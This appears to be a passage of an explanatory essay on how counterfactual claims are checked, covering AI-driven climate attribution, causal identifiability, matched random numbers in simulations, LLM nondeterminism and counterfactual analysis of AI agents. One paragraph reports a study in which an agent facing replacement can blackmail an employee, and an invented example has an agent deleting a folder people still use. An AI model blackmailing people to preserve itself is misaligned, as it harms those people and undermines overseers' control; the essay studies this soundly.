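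Neural networks can make a global weather forecast in minutes, so researchers could estimate how human-caused warming affects an event before it arrives. Jiménez-Esteve, Barriopedro and colleagues (2024), in *AI-driven weather forecasts enable anticipated attribution of extreme events*, tested this on past events with FourCastNet-v2. They subtracted the warming that climate models attribute to human activity from the starting state and ran the forecast again. In the second forecast, a heatwave in Spain and Portugal in August 2018 was about 1.5 °C cooler, in good agreement with studies made after the event.

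The useful period can be short. In forecasts of Storm Ciarán, which struck Europe in 2023, the effect of warming on winds and central pressure appeared one to two days in and disappeared after about four, when the network could no longer predict how the storm would form.

Networks of this kind can badly underestimate how fast tiny errors grow, but that matters less here because removing a century of warming is a much larger change than the changes that expose this defect. A more serious concern is that the networks were trained on data from recent decades, which include no pre-industrial atmosphere. Feser and Shepherd cite a study of another such model that simulated heatwaves realistically but underestimated future warming.

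Loer, Schillinger and Sippel (2026), in *Probabilistic storyline attribution using machine learning*, use a neural network instead of a forecast. They trained it on 90 runs of a single climate model to generate many possible temperature maps for a given pressure pattern and level of global warming. To attribute a heatwave, they keep the pattern fixed and change the level of warming. The maps still vary because temperature also depends on things the pattern doesn't determine, such as how dry the soil is. This variation lets them estimate probabilities, which a few nudged runs can't provide.

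By one estimate, human warming made the heat of the August 2003 European heatwave, in a region centred on France, 1.3 °C more intense and 5.7 times as likely, given the same pressure pattern. If that pattern recurred, the heat would be 1 °C more intense than in 2003 if it happened in 2028, and 2.7 °C more intense in 2053.

The temperature estimates are more reliable than the ratio. When Loer and colleagues tested the network against nudged simulations of a pre-industrial climate, its typical error was 0.91 °C, hardly more than the 0.84 °C for the actual climate. But each ratio comes from two sets of only 100 maps each. If 17 maps in one set and 3 in the other were hot enough, the ratio would be 5.7, but changing the 3 to 2 would raise it to 8.5, and changing it to 4 would lower it to 4.3. The network may also have learned the errors of the one climate model that supplied its training data.

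### Errors in the cooler climate

Holding the winds fixed doesn't help if the estimate of the cooler climate is wrong. Nobody has measured today's atmosphere without human warming, so researchers usually use climate models to estimate the difference between the two climates.

In a June 2026 preprint, *Structural warming biases distort extreme rainfall intensification estimates in event attribution*, Insua-Costa, Lemus-Cánovas and colleagues simulated the storm that killed more than 200 people around Valencia in October 2024, starting their simulations one to two days before the main rainfall. They then removed human warming, using either the pattern of warming in six climate models or the trend since 1940 in a reanalysis of past weather. Warming accounted for about 10% of the extreme rain when they used the climate models and about 30% when they used the reanalysis.

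The two versions have similar warming overall but distribute it differently with height. In the reanalysis, the air near the ground has warmed more and the air high above has warmed less. Warmer air near the ground holds more moisture, and the larger temperature difference with height helps storms grow. The reanalysis version also gave 13% stronger winds at higher levels. Insua-Costa and colleagues did not nudge their runs, and note that tight nudging would have suppressed this change in the winds.

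Data from weather balloons launched in Mallorca, about 250 kilometres away, support the reanalysis for the lower atmosphere, but they show only that the air warmed, not how much of the warming humans caused. Insua-Costa and colleagues argue that natural variations average out over 85 years, because in the climate models the trend since 1940 closely matches the warming since pre-industrial times. However, they compared the two in an average of six models, in which natural variations largely cancel anyway. The real atmosphere has had only one history, so chance can shift an observed regional trend considerably, even over fifty years. The 30% is therefore a good estimate of how much the observed warming added to the rain, but a less certain estimate of how much human-caused warming added.

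### What is held fixed decides the question

Thompson and colleagues compare studies of the 2021 heatwave in North America, which differ considerably on how the event would have gone. One study used pseudo-global warming, which runs a regional model with the actual weather at its borders, adjusted to a cooler climate.

| Method | What stays as it was | Effect on likelihood | Effect on temperature |
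|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based | Only the class of event | 150 times as likely | 2 °C hotter |
| Forecast-based | The state of the atmosphere at the start of the forecast | 8 times as likely | 1.3 °C hotter |
| Pseudo-global warming | The weather pattern at the region's borders | No estimate | 0.8 to 1 °C hotter |

Some of the variation has other causes. The regional study removed only 0.8 °C of global warming, while the other two removed about 1.2 °C. For each degree of global warming, the heatwave became about 1.7 °C hotter in the risk-based study and roughly 1 to 1.3 °C hotter in the others, so the temperature estimates are closer than they look. The ratios of 150 and 8 are much further apart. The risk-based study found the heatwave virtually impossible in a pre-industrial climate, and a ratio is very unstable when its denominator is close to zero. If P₀ is one in a million instead of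 one in 100,000, the ratio is ten times as large, and no weather record is long enough to distinguish the two probabilities.

In any chaotic system, holding part of the actual course of events fixed makes a particular counterfactual computable, because it stops the simulated runs from drifting apart. But the answer then leaves out every effect that the change would have had through the fixed part. This omission doesn't matter if the change could not have affected that part. For example, a historian can keep the weather over Kokura fixed when asking what would have happened if the bomber crew had received a different order. In a climate storyline, the change would have affected the winds, so keeping them fixed is a deliberate choice to study one effect of warming and ignore another.

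Whether that choice is reasonable depends on the question. City planners deciding how high to build flood walls need the overall probability of a flood, including any change in how often the dangerous weather pattern occurs. An engineer who wants to know whether the existing walls would survive last year's storm in a climate 2 °C warmer can keep the pattern fixed.

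## How can a counterfactual claim be checked?

The only way to check a counterfactual claim is to look for faults in how someone reached it, because nobody can observe the events it describes. The most basic fault is that the evidence fits several answers equally well.

### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

In the exam model from the first section, a student's score is 40 + 5X + U₂. Alice, who spent 4 hours a week in the study group, had a noise value U₂ of 8, so without the group she would have scored 48 and passed.

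Now suppose that whatever helps students in a group hurts them when they work alone. Talkative students, say, do well in discussion but can't concentrate by themselves. The equation stays the same for anyone who attends, but for a student with X = 0 it becomes

Y = 40 − U₂

Alice's noise value is still 8, so in this model she would have scored 32 without the group and failed.

No experiment can tell these models apart. A bell curve centred on zero looks the same when flipped, so in both models students without the group average 40, students with 4 hours average 60, and the spread around each average is 10. Both models also predict the same records for students who chose their own hours. The models differ only in how a student's score with the group relates to the same student's score without it, and no one can observe both scores for the same student.

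*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) states that if the noise variables are independent, the observed data and the causal diagram together determine the result of every intervention. The diagram records which variables directly affect which. A counterfactual also needs a coupling, a rule that links a case's outcome under one intervention to its outcome under another. *Causal Structure Learning* (2017), following Dawid, describes claims about that link as untestable in principle.

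For Alice, the link can be a single number, the correlation ρ between students' scores with 4 hours and their scores without the group. If the two scores jointly follow a bell curve, her expected score without the group is 40 + 8ρ, with a standard deviation of 10√(1 − ρ²).

| Correlation ρ | Alice's expected score without the group | Chance that she passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 44 | 45% |
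| 0 | 40 | 31% |
| −1 | 32 | 0% |

Every row is consistent with the results of any possible experiment. If the correlation is zero, Alice's actual score doesn't help, so the answer is the same 31% the dean would give for any student.

Some counterfactuals do not have this problem. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) examines which ones can be computed from the results of all possible interventions. If all we knew about Alice was last year's grade, a trial of the study group among students with that grade would answer the question, because the group could not have changed last year's grade. The problem arises when we also use her actual score, which the group affected.

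### Assumptions that give a single answer

Nasr-Esfahany and Kiciman (2023), in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models*, proved that a counterfactual is identifiable, meaning that the data allow only one answer, when the noise is one-dimensional and the mechanism is monotonic. In the exam example, this means that a single number sums up everything else about a student, and that a higher number always gives a higher score, however many hours the student attends. Students then keep the same rank with or without the group. Alice did better than about 79% of students with 4 hours, so without the group she would have done better than about 79% of students without it, which again gives 48. The flipped model violates the condition because a higher noise value raises the score with the group and lowers it without the group. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual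 Inference* adds that, for this case, the causal diagram must also be known and the noise variables must be independent.

The guarantee no longer holds if the noise has several dimensions, such as general ability and a separate talent for working alone. Nasr-Esfahany and Kiciman prove that counterfactuals are then not identifiable in general, even with a known diagram and no hidden common causes. Their warning is mainly for people who train neural networks to learn the equations from data. A network trained on exam records would learn some relation between the two scores without evidence for it, and another relation would predict the records just as well. Nasr-Esfahany and Kiciman propose estimating the worst error such a network could make on a counterfactual. In their tests, this error was negligible for a model whose counterfactuals were identifiable.

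In a chaotic system, the monotonic condition can hold at each step but fail over many steps. A larger noise value at one step raises the next state, but after ten steps of stretching and folding, it may have raised or lowered the result. A record of every step can therefore identify a counterfactual that a record of only the start and end cannot, although it may still be impossible to compute the answer accurately.

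### Reporting a range

When nobody can defend the assumptions behind a counterfactual claim, its probability should be given as a range. Balke and Pearl note that without knowing the form of the equations, one can calculate only bounds on a counterfactual's probability.

The aspirin trial gave a wide range, from 29% to 71%, for the chance that aspirin made the difference. Other results can give a narrower range. If 90% of students pass with the study group and 30% pass without it, then by the same reasoning between 20% and 30% pass either way. So if a student passed with the group, the chance that they would have passed anyway is between 20/90 and 30/90, or 22% to 33%. If both rates were 50%, the range would be 0% to 100%.

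An added assumption can narrow the range further. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) describes the four ways a yes-or-no outcome can respond to a yes-or-no cause. In the exam example, a student may pass with or without the group, fail with or without it, pass only with it, or pass only without it. If we assume nobody passes only without it, the range shrinks to its upper end, 33%.

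For larger models, a computer can search for the lowest and highest possible counterfactual answers. *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data* (2021) proves that when the observed variables take finitely many values, models whose noise also takes finitely many values can reproduce every possible set of counterfactual answers, so the computer only needs to search those models.

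The causal diagram may be uncertain too. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a tax authority checking whether its fraud detector treats immigrants unfairly. A local man has an income of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. His income as an immigrant would be 0.7 if being local adds 0.2 to income, but still 0.9 if nationality has no effect on income. The detector may treat these incomes differently, so the audit's result may depend on whether the diagram has an arrow from nationality to income.

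Valério and colleagues used an algorithm to infer diagrams from 100 resampled versions of a dataset and report how much the counterfactuals vary among them. In simulated data with a protected attribute, such as nationality, and two other variables, the variance of one variable's counterfactual values was 0.15. The variance fell to 0.003 when they required that the attribute could affect the others but not the reverse, and to zero when they ruled out any direct arrow from the attribute to that variable. In the last case the diagrams agreed only because of what the researchers had ruled out, so their agreement doesn't show that the counterfactuals are correct.

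### Distance from the data

A study group that meets for 10 hours a week may be unlike any group in the records. King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, prove that the farther an imagined case is from the data, the more the answer depends on the choice of model. Suppose students with 0, 2 and 4 hours average exactly 40, 50 and 60. A straight line and a slightly bent curve both fit:

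line: 40 + 5X

curve: 40 + 5X − 0.05·X(X − 2)(X − 4)

| Hours | Line | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 44.85 |
| 3 | 55 | 55.15 |
| 10 | 90 | 66 |

The choice hardly matters between the observed values, but at 10 hours it changes the answer by 24 points. Checking the fit would not reveal this, because the fit to the data is perfect.

King and Zeng's test for this is whether the imagined case lies inside the convex hull of the observed cases, the set of all their weighted averages. With one variable, the hull is the range from the lowest value to the highest. With two, a case can be within the range of each variable and still be outside the hull. Suppose the records cover students who spend no time in the group and sleep 8 or 9 hours a night, and students who spend 6 hours a week in it and sleep 5 or 6. Three hours in the group with 7 hours of sleep is inside the hull, halfway between two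 observed cases. Six hours in the group with 9 hours of sleep is outside, although both numbers appear in the records. The test needs no model of the outcome, so a researcher can run it before fitting one.

In 2008, Nicholas Sambanis and Alexander Michaelides proposed other measures, which rely on assumptions that observational data can't test. In their reply, *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* (2009), King and Zeng accept that their test may be too cautious if those assumptions are true, but argue that researchers are usually not sure of them. If a counterfactual fails the test, its answer depends on the model, which is a serious problem when the model is a line fitted to exam scores but much less of one when it is the law of gravity.

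The test also offers little protection against chaos. A changed starting state for the Lorenz system can lie in the middle of thousands of recorded states, and the path from it still becomes unpredictable. The weather takes millions of numbers to describe, so practically any imagined state lies outside the hull of the records. The test suits questions about towns, schools or countries that a few variables describe reasonably well.

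### When one extra random number changes everything

In a simulation, a researcher can run the same town with and without a change, but the two runs can also differ by chance.

A computer gets its "random" numbers from a formula that turns a starting value, the seed, into a long list, and the same seed gives the same list. Suppose the list begins 0.62, 0.15, 0.81, 0.22, and a simulated person catches flu if their number is below 0.3. We then vaccinate Dana, which lowers her threshold to 0.1, and the program draws one more number to decide whether she has a sore arm.

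| Decision | No vaccine | Vaccine, one shared list | Vaccine, matched numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's sore arm | – | 0.62 | a separate number |
| Dana's flu | 0.62, healthy | 0.15, healthy | 0.62, healthy |
| Erik's flu | 0.15, ill | 0.81, healthy | 0.15, ill |
| Fay's flu | 0.81, healthy | 0.22, ill | 0.81, healthy |

With the shared list, vaccinating Dana appears to cure Erik and infect Fay, even though the three never meet. This happens because the extra draw shifts everyone else's number by one place.

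Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, point out that most disease simulations that follow individual people have this flaw. They fix it by giving each kind of decision its own list of random numbers and each person a permanent position in that list. If three people at positions 0, 5 and 21 fall ill, the program draws 22 numbers to decide how severe the illness is and throws away 19, so that nobody's number depends on what other people are doing. To decide whether one person infects another, the program combines a number from each of them, so the pair gets the same combined number in both runs.

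The benefit for averages comes from the formula for the variance of a difference:

var(A − B) = var(A) + var(B) − 2 cov(A, B)

If the total number of cases in each run has a standard deviation of 10 and the runs are unrelated, the difference has a standard deviation of about 14. If matching raises their correlation to 0.99, it falls to 1.4, and a researcher needs only a hundredth as many runs for the same precision. The actual savings in Klein and colleagues' simulations varied enormously:

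| Simulated programme | Outcome | Reduction in runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing severe bleeding after birth, 10% of mothers covered | Maternal deaths | 38-fold |
| The same, 90% covered | Maternal deaths | 3-fold |
| Vaccination, 5% covered | Infections | over 10-fold |
| Vaccination, 90% covered | Infections | about 20% |
| Circumcision against HIV, after 5 years | Infections averted | 24-fold |
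| The same, after 50 years | Infections averted | 1.4-fold |

Matching reduces the computation needed by less when the programme affects more people, directly or through others. In many runs with a shared list, continuing the HIV programme also appeared to cause infections. With matching, this happened in very few runs, and in those runs it may be a genuine result of the model, since one avoided infection can alter a chain of later ones.

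### What matching can't settle

Matching can reuse a person's random numbers only for events that occur in both runs. A woman who survives childbirth in only one run may have another child, who has no counterpart in the other run. Klein and colleagues use a parent's random number to assign each newborn's position, so that one additional birth doesn't shift all later ones, though two babies can end up with the same position and therefore the same random numbers. Contacts are even harder to match, because adding one person to a group looking for partners may change who pairs up with whom. Klein and colleagues offer methods that keep such changes small or local. But if two people meet only in the counterfactual run, the factual run has no random number for that meeting, so the program has to generate one.

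Even for events in both runs, matching means choosing a coupling. In the flu example, unvaccinated people fall ill if their number is below 0.3 and vaccinated people if it is below 0.1, so everyone who gets ill despite the vaccine would also have been ill without it. A programmer could instead make vaccinated people ill when their number is above 0.9. The rates would still be 30% and 10%, but everyone who got ill after the vaccine would have stayed well without it. No trial of the vaccine could show which program was right. The Gumbel-max model, which applies the same idea to a language model's choice of words, involves a similar choice.

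Klein and colleagues say that when two runs use matched random numbers, every remaining difference between them comes from the mechanisms in the model. That is true of the two runs, and matching makes the average difference much easier to estimate. But what would have happened to Erik still depends on a convention in the code.

### Forking a simulated society

*SocioVerse2*, a system from September 2026, simulates societies in which language models can make the people's decisions. A researcher can test a change by forking a run (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The program copies the recorded actions up to the fork, and the model makes new decisions only after that point. The paper's example copies the opening steps of an eight-step run about opinions, then continues it once with a media campaign at step 5 and once without.

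If a language model's answers are partly random, two forks of a simulation could diverge with no change at all, much as Erik and Fay's fates changed with the shared list. Zhang and colleagues conclude that any difference after the fork is due to the declared change alone, because the population, the decision rule, the seed and the history are the same. But the seed they describe fixes who is in the population, and they give no method for fixing the model's later random choices when they describe forking. They ran their simulation of housing in Chicago at a temperature of 0.7, at which the same question can get different answers. In a study of opinions on social media, they used a temperature of 0, which removes most of this variation.

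The design already includes an unchanged fork as the control, but their account compares it only with the changed fork. Comparing it with the original run, or with a second unchanged fork, would show how much difference chance alone can make. This is the replay test from the second section, applied to a simulated society. Suppose support for a policy typically varies by 3 percentage points between unchanged forks. If support ends 3 points higher in a single fork with a campaign, that is no evidence that the campaign worked. With 20 forks of each kind, the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.95 points, and an average gap of 3 points would be convincing.

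Repeated runs suggest that chance has little effect on some averages. In the Chicago simulation, Zhang and colleagues ran the model five times, each time starting from the city's 2010 pattern with 15% of households randomly displaced, and measured segregation on an index from 0 to 1. The Black–White index rose from 0.716 to 0.782 on average, and the confidence interval of ±0.005 implies that single runs typically differed by only about 0.004. When they removed race from the model's instructions in a smaller part of the city, the index fell by 0.033 instead of rising by 0.110, a difference far too large to be explained by sampling. These results don't support claims about where a particular household would have moved. Zhang and colleagues also describe comparisons between forks as internal to the simulation, and say that claims about real effects need outside evidence.

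### Checking one claim from start to finish

An invented example shows how the checks work together. A town of 10,000 people vaccinated 2,000 of them against flu in October. By spring, 2,600 had been ill, including Maria, who was unvaccinated and fell ill in February. A councillor says that Maria would have stayed healthy if the town had vaccinated 4,000 people.

Before we can check the claim, we have to specify what it supposes. We can suppose that a lottery chooses the other 2,000 people and that Maria still isn't one of them. The change can then help her only by protecting the people around her.

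The next check is identifiability, which means whether the data can determine the answer. Suppose a trial that randomised whole towns found that 30% of unvaccinated people fell ill where a fifth of residents had the vaccine, and 18% where two-fifths did. Of every 30 unvaccinated people who, like Maria, fell ill at the lower coverage, at most 18 would also have fallen ill at the higher coverage, and possibly none. Her chance of staying healthy at the higher coverage was therefore between 40% and 100%. It would be exactly 40% if extra vaccinations never led to anyone's illness, but a neighbour who escaped flu in December because of them could catch it in February and pass it to Maria.

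The trial included towns of this size that vaccinated 40% of residents, so the imagined case is close to the data. A claim about vaccinating 95% would have failed this check.

The council then simulates the town in pairs of runs with matched random numbers. When both runs have the same vaccinations, their results are identical, so the program adds no differences of its own. When one run has the additional vaccinations, it has between 900 and 1,600 fewer cases in 95 of 100 pairs, in line with the trial. In 70% of the pairs in which Maria falls ill without the additional vaccinations, she stays healthy with them. That 70% is within the bounds, but it depends on how the program matches the random numbers, so the council shouldn't report it as the chance that the additional vaccinations would have kept her healthy.

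Finally, Maria fell ill four months after the vaccinations. Even if the change had completely reshuffled who met whom by February, her chance of staying healthy would probably have been lower than the 82% for unvaccinated people in general. Her actual illness is evidence that she meets many people or catches flu easily, and that would still have been true.

The checks support the claim that if the town had vaccinated 4,000 people by lottery and Maria had not been one of them, there would probably have been 900 to 1,600 fewer cases, and her chance of escaping the flu would have been between 40% and 82%. The councillor can't say that she would have stayed healthy.

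## Can one say what an AI agent would have done otherwise?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running commands or sending messages, until it finishes a task. Suppose an office tells an agent to clear out old project files, and it deletes a folder that people are still using. Investigators may ask whether the agent would have kept the folder if the instruction had said "archive" instead of "clear out", if it had not misread a date at step 6, or if a second agent had checked its plan.

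In one respect, these questions are easier than asking whether Maria would have caught flu. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses its fixed parameters and the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Anyone with the full transcript therefore knows the model's state before every step, whereas nobody knows the exact state of the weather. But the model computes each token from all the text before it, so changing one token can alter everything that follows.

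### How far this resembles chaos

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, made tiny changes to the numbers that represent a prompt inside a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model always picked the most probable word, so there was no random sampling. In about 90% of the pairs of runs, the texts were identical at first, and the difference between the internal states could even shrink. Then the difference changed which word the model picked, and the runs quickly diverged.

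In the Lorenz system, a small gap between two runs grows at a fairly steady average rate. In a language model's text, the gap doesn't show until a word changes, and then it jumps, so an exponential curve usually fits it badly. Jaca and colleagues conclude that the Lyapunov exponent can't be estimated robustly because words are discrete, so they count the words before the first difference instead.

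They also limited the model to a window of the most recent words. With a medium-sized window, the runs never separated. Both runs produced the same words until the altered prompt dropped out of the window, and from then on the model had identical text to work from in each. The Lorenz system has no step that removes small differences in this way.

*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) describes a loop that feeds a blend of possible words back into the model instead of a single word. In one run of a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the internal state was chaotic, with a largest Lyapunov exponent of 0.091 per step, so small differences doubled about every 7.6 steps. Yet the most probable word followed the same seven-word cycle for all 2,000 steps.

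Researchers have not yet established an exponent for ordinary text. *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025) reports sensitivity to small changes in the input, but its "quasi-Lyapunov" exponents describe growth from layer to layer inside the network, not from word to word. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes that nobody has measured the exponent for text generation, although a table in the review lists the divergence of nearby texts as measured. Researchers have seen texts diverge, but without a reliable rate of divergence they cannot calculate a prediction horizon.

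Farid also points out that the text gets longer at every step, so the system never returns to an earlier state. Any claim about attractors can therefore apply only to the most recent words, and even those can be repetitive rather than chaotic. When GPT-2, a small model from 2019, always chose the most probable word, it ended up repeating itself for 37 of 40 prompts.

### Why an exact replay can fail

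Before changing anything, investigators should check whether they can reproduce the original run. The temperature setting controls how randomly the program chooses words. At zero, the program always picks the most probable word, so the same prompt should always give the same text.

In September 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab sent one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, a count that Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) also reports. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

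The differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them in that order, the total stays at 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A language model adds up millions of numbers for each word, and when two words are almost equally probable, the order of addition can determine which one the model produces.

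According to the company's explanation, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the order can change from one request to the next because a server processes several people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch varies with demand. The batch size affects how the server divides up its sums, so an answer can depend on how many other people are using the service.

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this with code that adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers then matched. Morph, which sells AI tools for editing code, puts the overhead at about 34%.

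Different hardware causes the same problem. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With the 16-bit format BF16, which keeps only two or three significant digits, one reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9% and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens. Results were almost perfectly reproducible with 32-bit numbers, which the paper recommends. It also offers a compromise that stores the model in 16 bits but calculates in 32.

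*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) presents a lower-overhead correction that adds less than 4% to the response time when a server handles at most four requests at once. The correction brings the results of different number formats closer together but doesn't guarantee identical text.

These effects matter more in long agent runs than in short answers. If rounding has a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing each word, a run of 10,000 words has a 63% chance of at least one change. As with a forked society, investigators need to replay the run several times without changing anything, then compare those replays with the ones they altered.

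### Fixing the sampling noise

Most agents run at a temperature above zero, so investigators also have to deal with deliberate randomness. The Gumbel-max model treats this randomness as noise that they can hold fixed. It gives every possible word its own random number, drawn from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail. The program adds this number to the logarithm of the word's probability and picks the word with the highest total. Each word's chance of being picked is then exactly the probability the model assigned to it.

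Here is the step at which the office's agent chose what to do with the folder, with invented numbers:

| | Delete | Ask | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after "clear out" | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Logarithm of the probability | −0.69 | −1.20 | −1.61 |
| Noise | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Total | **0.21** | −1.00 | −1.21 |
| Probability after "archive" | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Logarithm of the probability | −1.61 | −1.20 | −0.69 |
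| Total with the same noise | −0.71 | −1.00 | **−0.29** |

The agent deleted the folder, but with "archive" in the instruction and the same noise, it would have moved it. To continue the counterfactual run, the program adds the new word to the text, runs the model to get new probabilities, and reuses the noise from the next step of the original run.

If the agent's software recorded its noise, the abduction step only requires looking it up. Otherwise, investigators have to consider every set of noise values that would have led the agent to choose "delete". In this example, that gives a 40% chance that the agent would still have deleted the folder, a 14% chance that it would have asked and a 46% chance that it would have moved it. Without the evidence from the original run, the chance of deletion would be 20%.

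These figures depend on how the software turns random numbers into words. Many programs draw one number between 0 and 1 and choose the word whose range contains it. Suppose a number below 0.5 means "delete" after "clear out", while after "archive" a number below 0.2 means "delete" and one between 0.2 and 0.5 means "ask". The agent deleted the folder after "clear out", so its number was below 0.5. After "archive", it would therefore have had a 40% chance of deleting the folder and a 60% chance of asking, but it could not have moved it. The two programs choose any given word at the same rate, so their output can't show which one the agent used. This is the identifiability problem again, but here it can be solved by reading the source code.

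Reusing the noise also becomes less meaningful as the texts diverge. If the new answer begins with an extra word such as "First", every later word moves one place along and gets noise originally used for a different word. The same thing happened to Erik and Fay when Dana's vaccination used up an extra random number.

### Noise at the level of meaning

Even without such a shift, the same word can mean different things in different situations. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text adventure with numbered options. An agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. The counterfactual question is what it would have done if it had met a lion, in a scene where option 2 is to face the animal. The Gumbel-max model infers that the noise favoured the token "2", so it makes facing the lion more likely, even though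 the agent's choice to hide from the bear suggests that it was being cautious.

Pona and colleagues therefore label each action by its meaning, such as cautious or bold, and infer the noise for the label. Suppose that in the lion scene the model gives options 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%, and that options 1 and 3 are cautious. The method has three steps:

1. *Abduction.* The agent was cautious with the bear, so infer the noise that would have led to a cautious choice.
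2. *Prediction of the meaning.* Apply this noise to the lion scene. Suppose it raises the chance of a cautious choice from 50% to 80%.
3. *Return to actions.* Divide the 80% between options 1 and 3 in proportion to their original probabilities. Option 1 gets 48%, option 3 gets 32% and option 2 keeps the remaining 20%.

They tested the method on text written by small models. In one experiment, GPT-2 XL completed 250 short biographies, and the researchers altered its internal state to make the subjects female instead of male. In another, they changed the last word of a prompt taken from a Reddit comment. They measured how often the most likely profession or emotion in the counterfactual text differed from the original:

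| Experiment | Noise for words | Noise for meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Profession, GPT-2 XL | 40% | 4% |
| Emotion, GPT-2 XL | 32% | 2% |
| Emotion, Llama 3.2 1B | 37% | 5% |

The improvement was smaller when another language model chose the categories. For emotional text from Llama, the rate then fell only from 67% to 41%.

The figures show that the method preserves the chosen meaning, as its designers intended, but not that its counterfactuals are correct. Changing the subject's gender may really have led the model to write a different profession, because models learn gender stereotypes about professions from their training data. An investigator looking for that bias would miss much of it by using a method that steers the text back to the original profession. The answer depends largely on what one chooses to preserve, as it does with the winds in a climate storyline.

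The paper's account of its third test, on games where each action has a fixed label, is also incomplete. If the action fully determines the label, there is no noise in the label to infer. The formulas as written draw new noise for the action, so the result should be the interventional distribution, which does not depend on the original choice. But the reported example shifts towards the original label, so the program must have assigned noise to the label in some other way.

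### Agents that act on the outside world

An agent's transcript doesn't contain everything that affected the result. If the office's agent had moved the folder, what happened next would have depended on the file system and the people using it. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) addresses this problem for an agent that controls a mobile phone network. An operator types a request, the agent configures a base station, the network returns measurements of speed and delay, and the agent writes a report. Afterwards, the operator asks what the report would have contained if the request had been different.

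The agent's own noise was logged, so the method reuses it. The network's noise, such as random bursts of traffic, is unknown, so Farzaneh and colleagues train a neural network on many simulated runs to infer which noise values could have produced the recorded measurements. They then simulate the new configuration with the inferred noise, and the agent writes its report on the result.

They compared this with two kinds of fresh run that ignored the original episode. In each of 100 cases, they used GPT-4 to judge which of the three reports was closest to the true counterfactual.

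| Method | Average error in speed | Average error in delay | Judged closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator with recorded and inferred noise | 0.15 | 0.35 | 92% |
| Fresh run of the network itself | 0.28 | 0.52 | 8% |
| Fresh run of the simulator | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0% |

Evidence about the particular episode mattered more than a realistic network. A simplified simulator with noise matched to the episode did better than the network itself with new noise. The runs covered only 5 to 10 seconds, which helps because evidence about the original conditions becomes less useful over time.

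However, the "network itself" was also a simulation, more detailed but built with the same software. The researchers knew the true counterfactual only because they could rerun it with the same seed. This also limits their second method, which produces a set of possible reports and guarantees, with high confidence, that the set usually includes an acceptable one. They used 150 cases with known counterfactuals to decide how many reports to generate. The operator of a physical network has no such cases and would have to assume that a guarantee obtained from simulations also holds for the real network.

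### Resampling from a single step

Investigators often want to know how much a step mattered, which doesn't require a single alternative history. To find out, they can restart the agent many times from just before the step, with new noise each time.

Suppose the office's agent misread a date at step 6. The investigators restore the files and transcript to their state just before that step and run the agent from there 100 times. It deletes the folder in 30 runs. When they do the same from just after the misreading, it deletes the folder in 90. The misreading raised the chance of deletion from about 30% to 90%, an increase of 60 percentage points with a standard error of about 5.5. The investigators still can't say that, given the same chance events that day, the agent would not have deleted the folder if it had read the date correctly.

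In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues applied this idea to the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations from that point and compared those that kept the sentence with those in which the model wrote something different. Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step affected the final answer more than sentences that carried out a calculation. The decision that led to a calculation can therefore matter more than a mistake in the arithmetic, even if the mistake is easy to see in a transcript.

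*Thought Branches* (2025), by Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, used resampling to test whether an agent's stated reasons influence what it does. In one set of scenarios, the agent learns that a company plans to replace it, and it has a chance to blackmail an employee. Its sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether it blackmailed the employee, though someone reading a single transcript could easily have taken them for the motive.

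The study also found two problems with editing a transcript directly. Sentences that a person writes into the reasoning may be unlike anything the model would have written, and they had smaller and less stable effects than sentences the model generated itself. If someone deletes a sentence, the model may write the same thought again a few lines later, so the researchers kept resampling whenever the thought came back. Some planning statements were hard to remove this way, but removing them had large effects.

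Resampling gives an interventional distribution for the situation just before the step. It uses all the evidence up to that point and none from later. Leaving out the later evidence loses little in a long run, because once the texts have diverged, the old noise no longer corresponds to anything in the new run.

### Finding the decisive error

When several agents work together, a failed run may contain hundreds of messages, and resampling from each of them would take a lot of compute. Can a language model find the mistake by reading the log instead?

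*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tested methods for identifying the agent and step responsible for failures in 127 multi-agent systems. It defines the decisive error as the earliest step at which correcting an agent's action would have turned the failure into a success. People read the logs and marked the agent and step they held responsible. Some methods did worse than guessing. The best method for identifying the agent matched their choice 53.5% of the time, and the best method for identifying the step matched it only 14.2% of the time.

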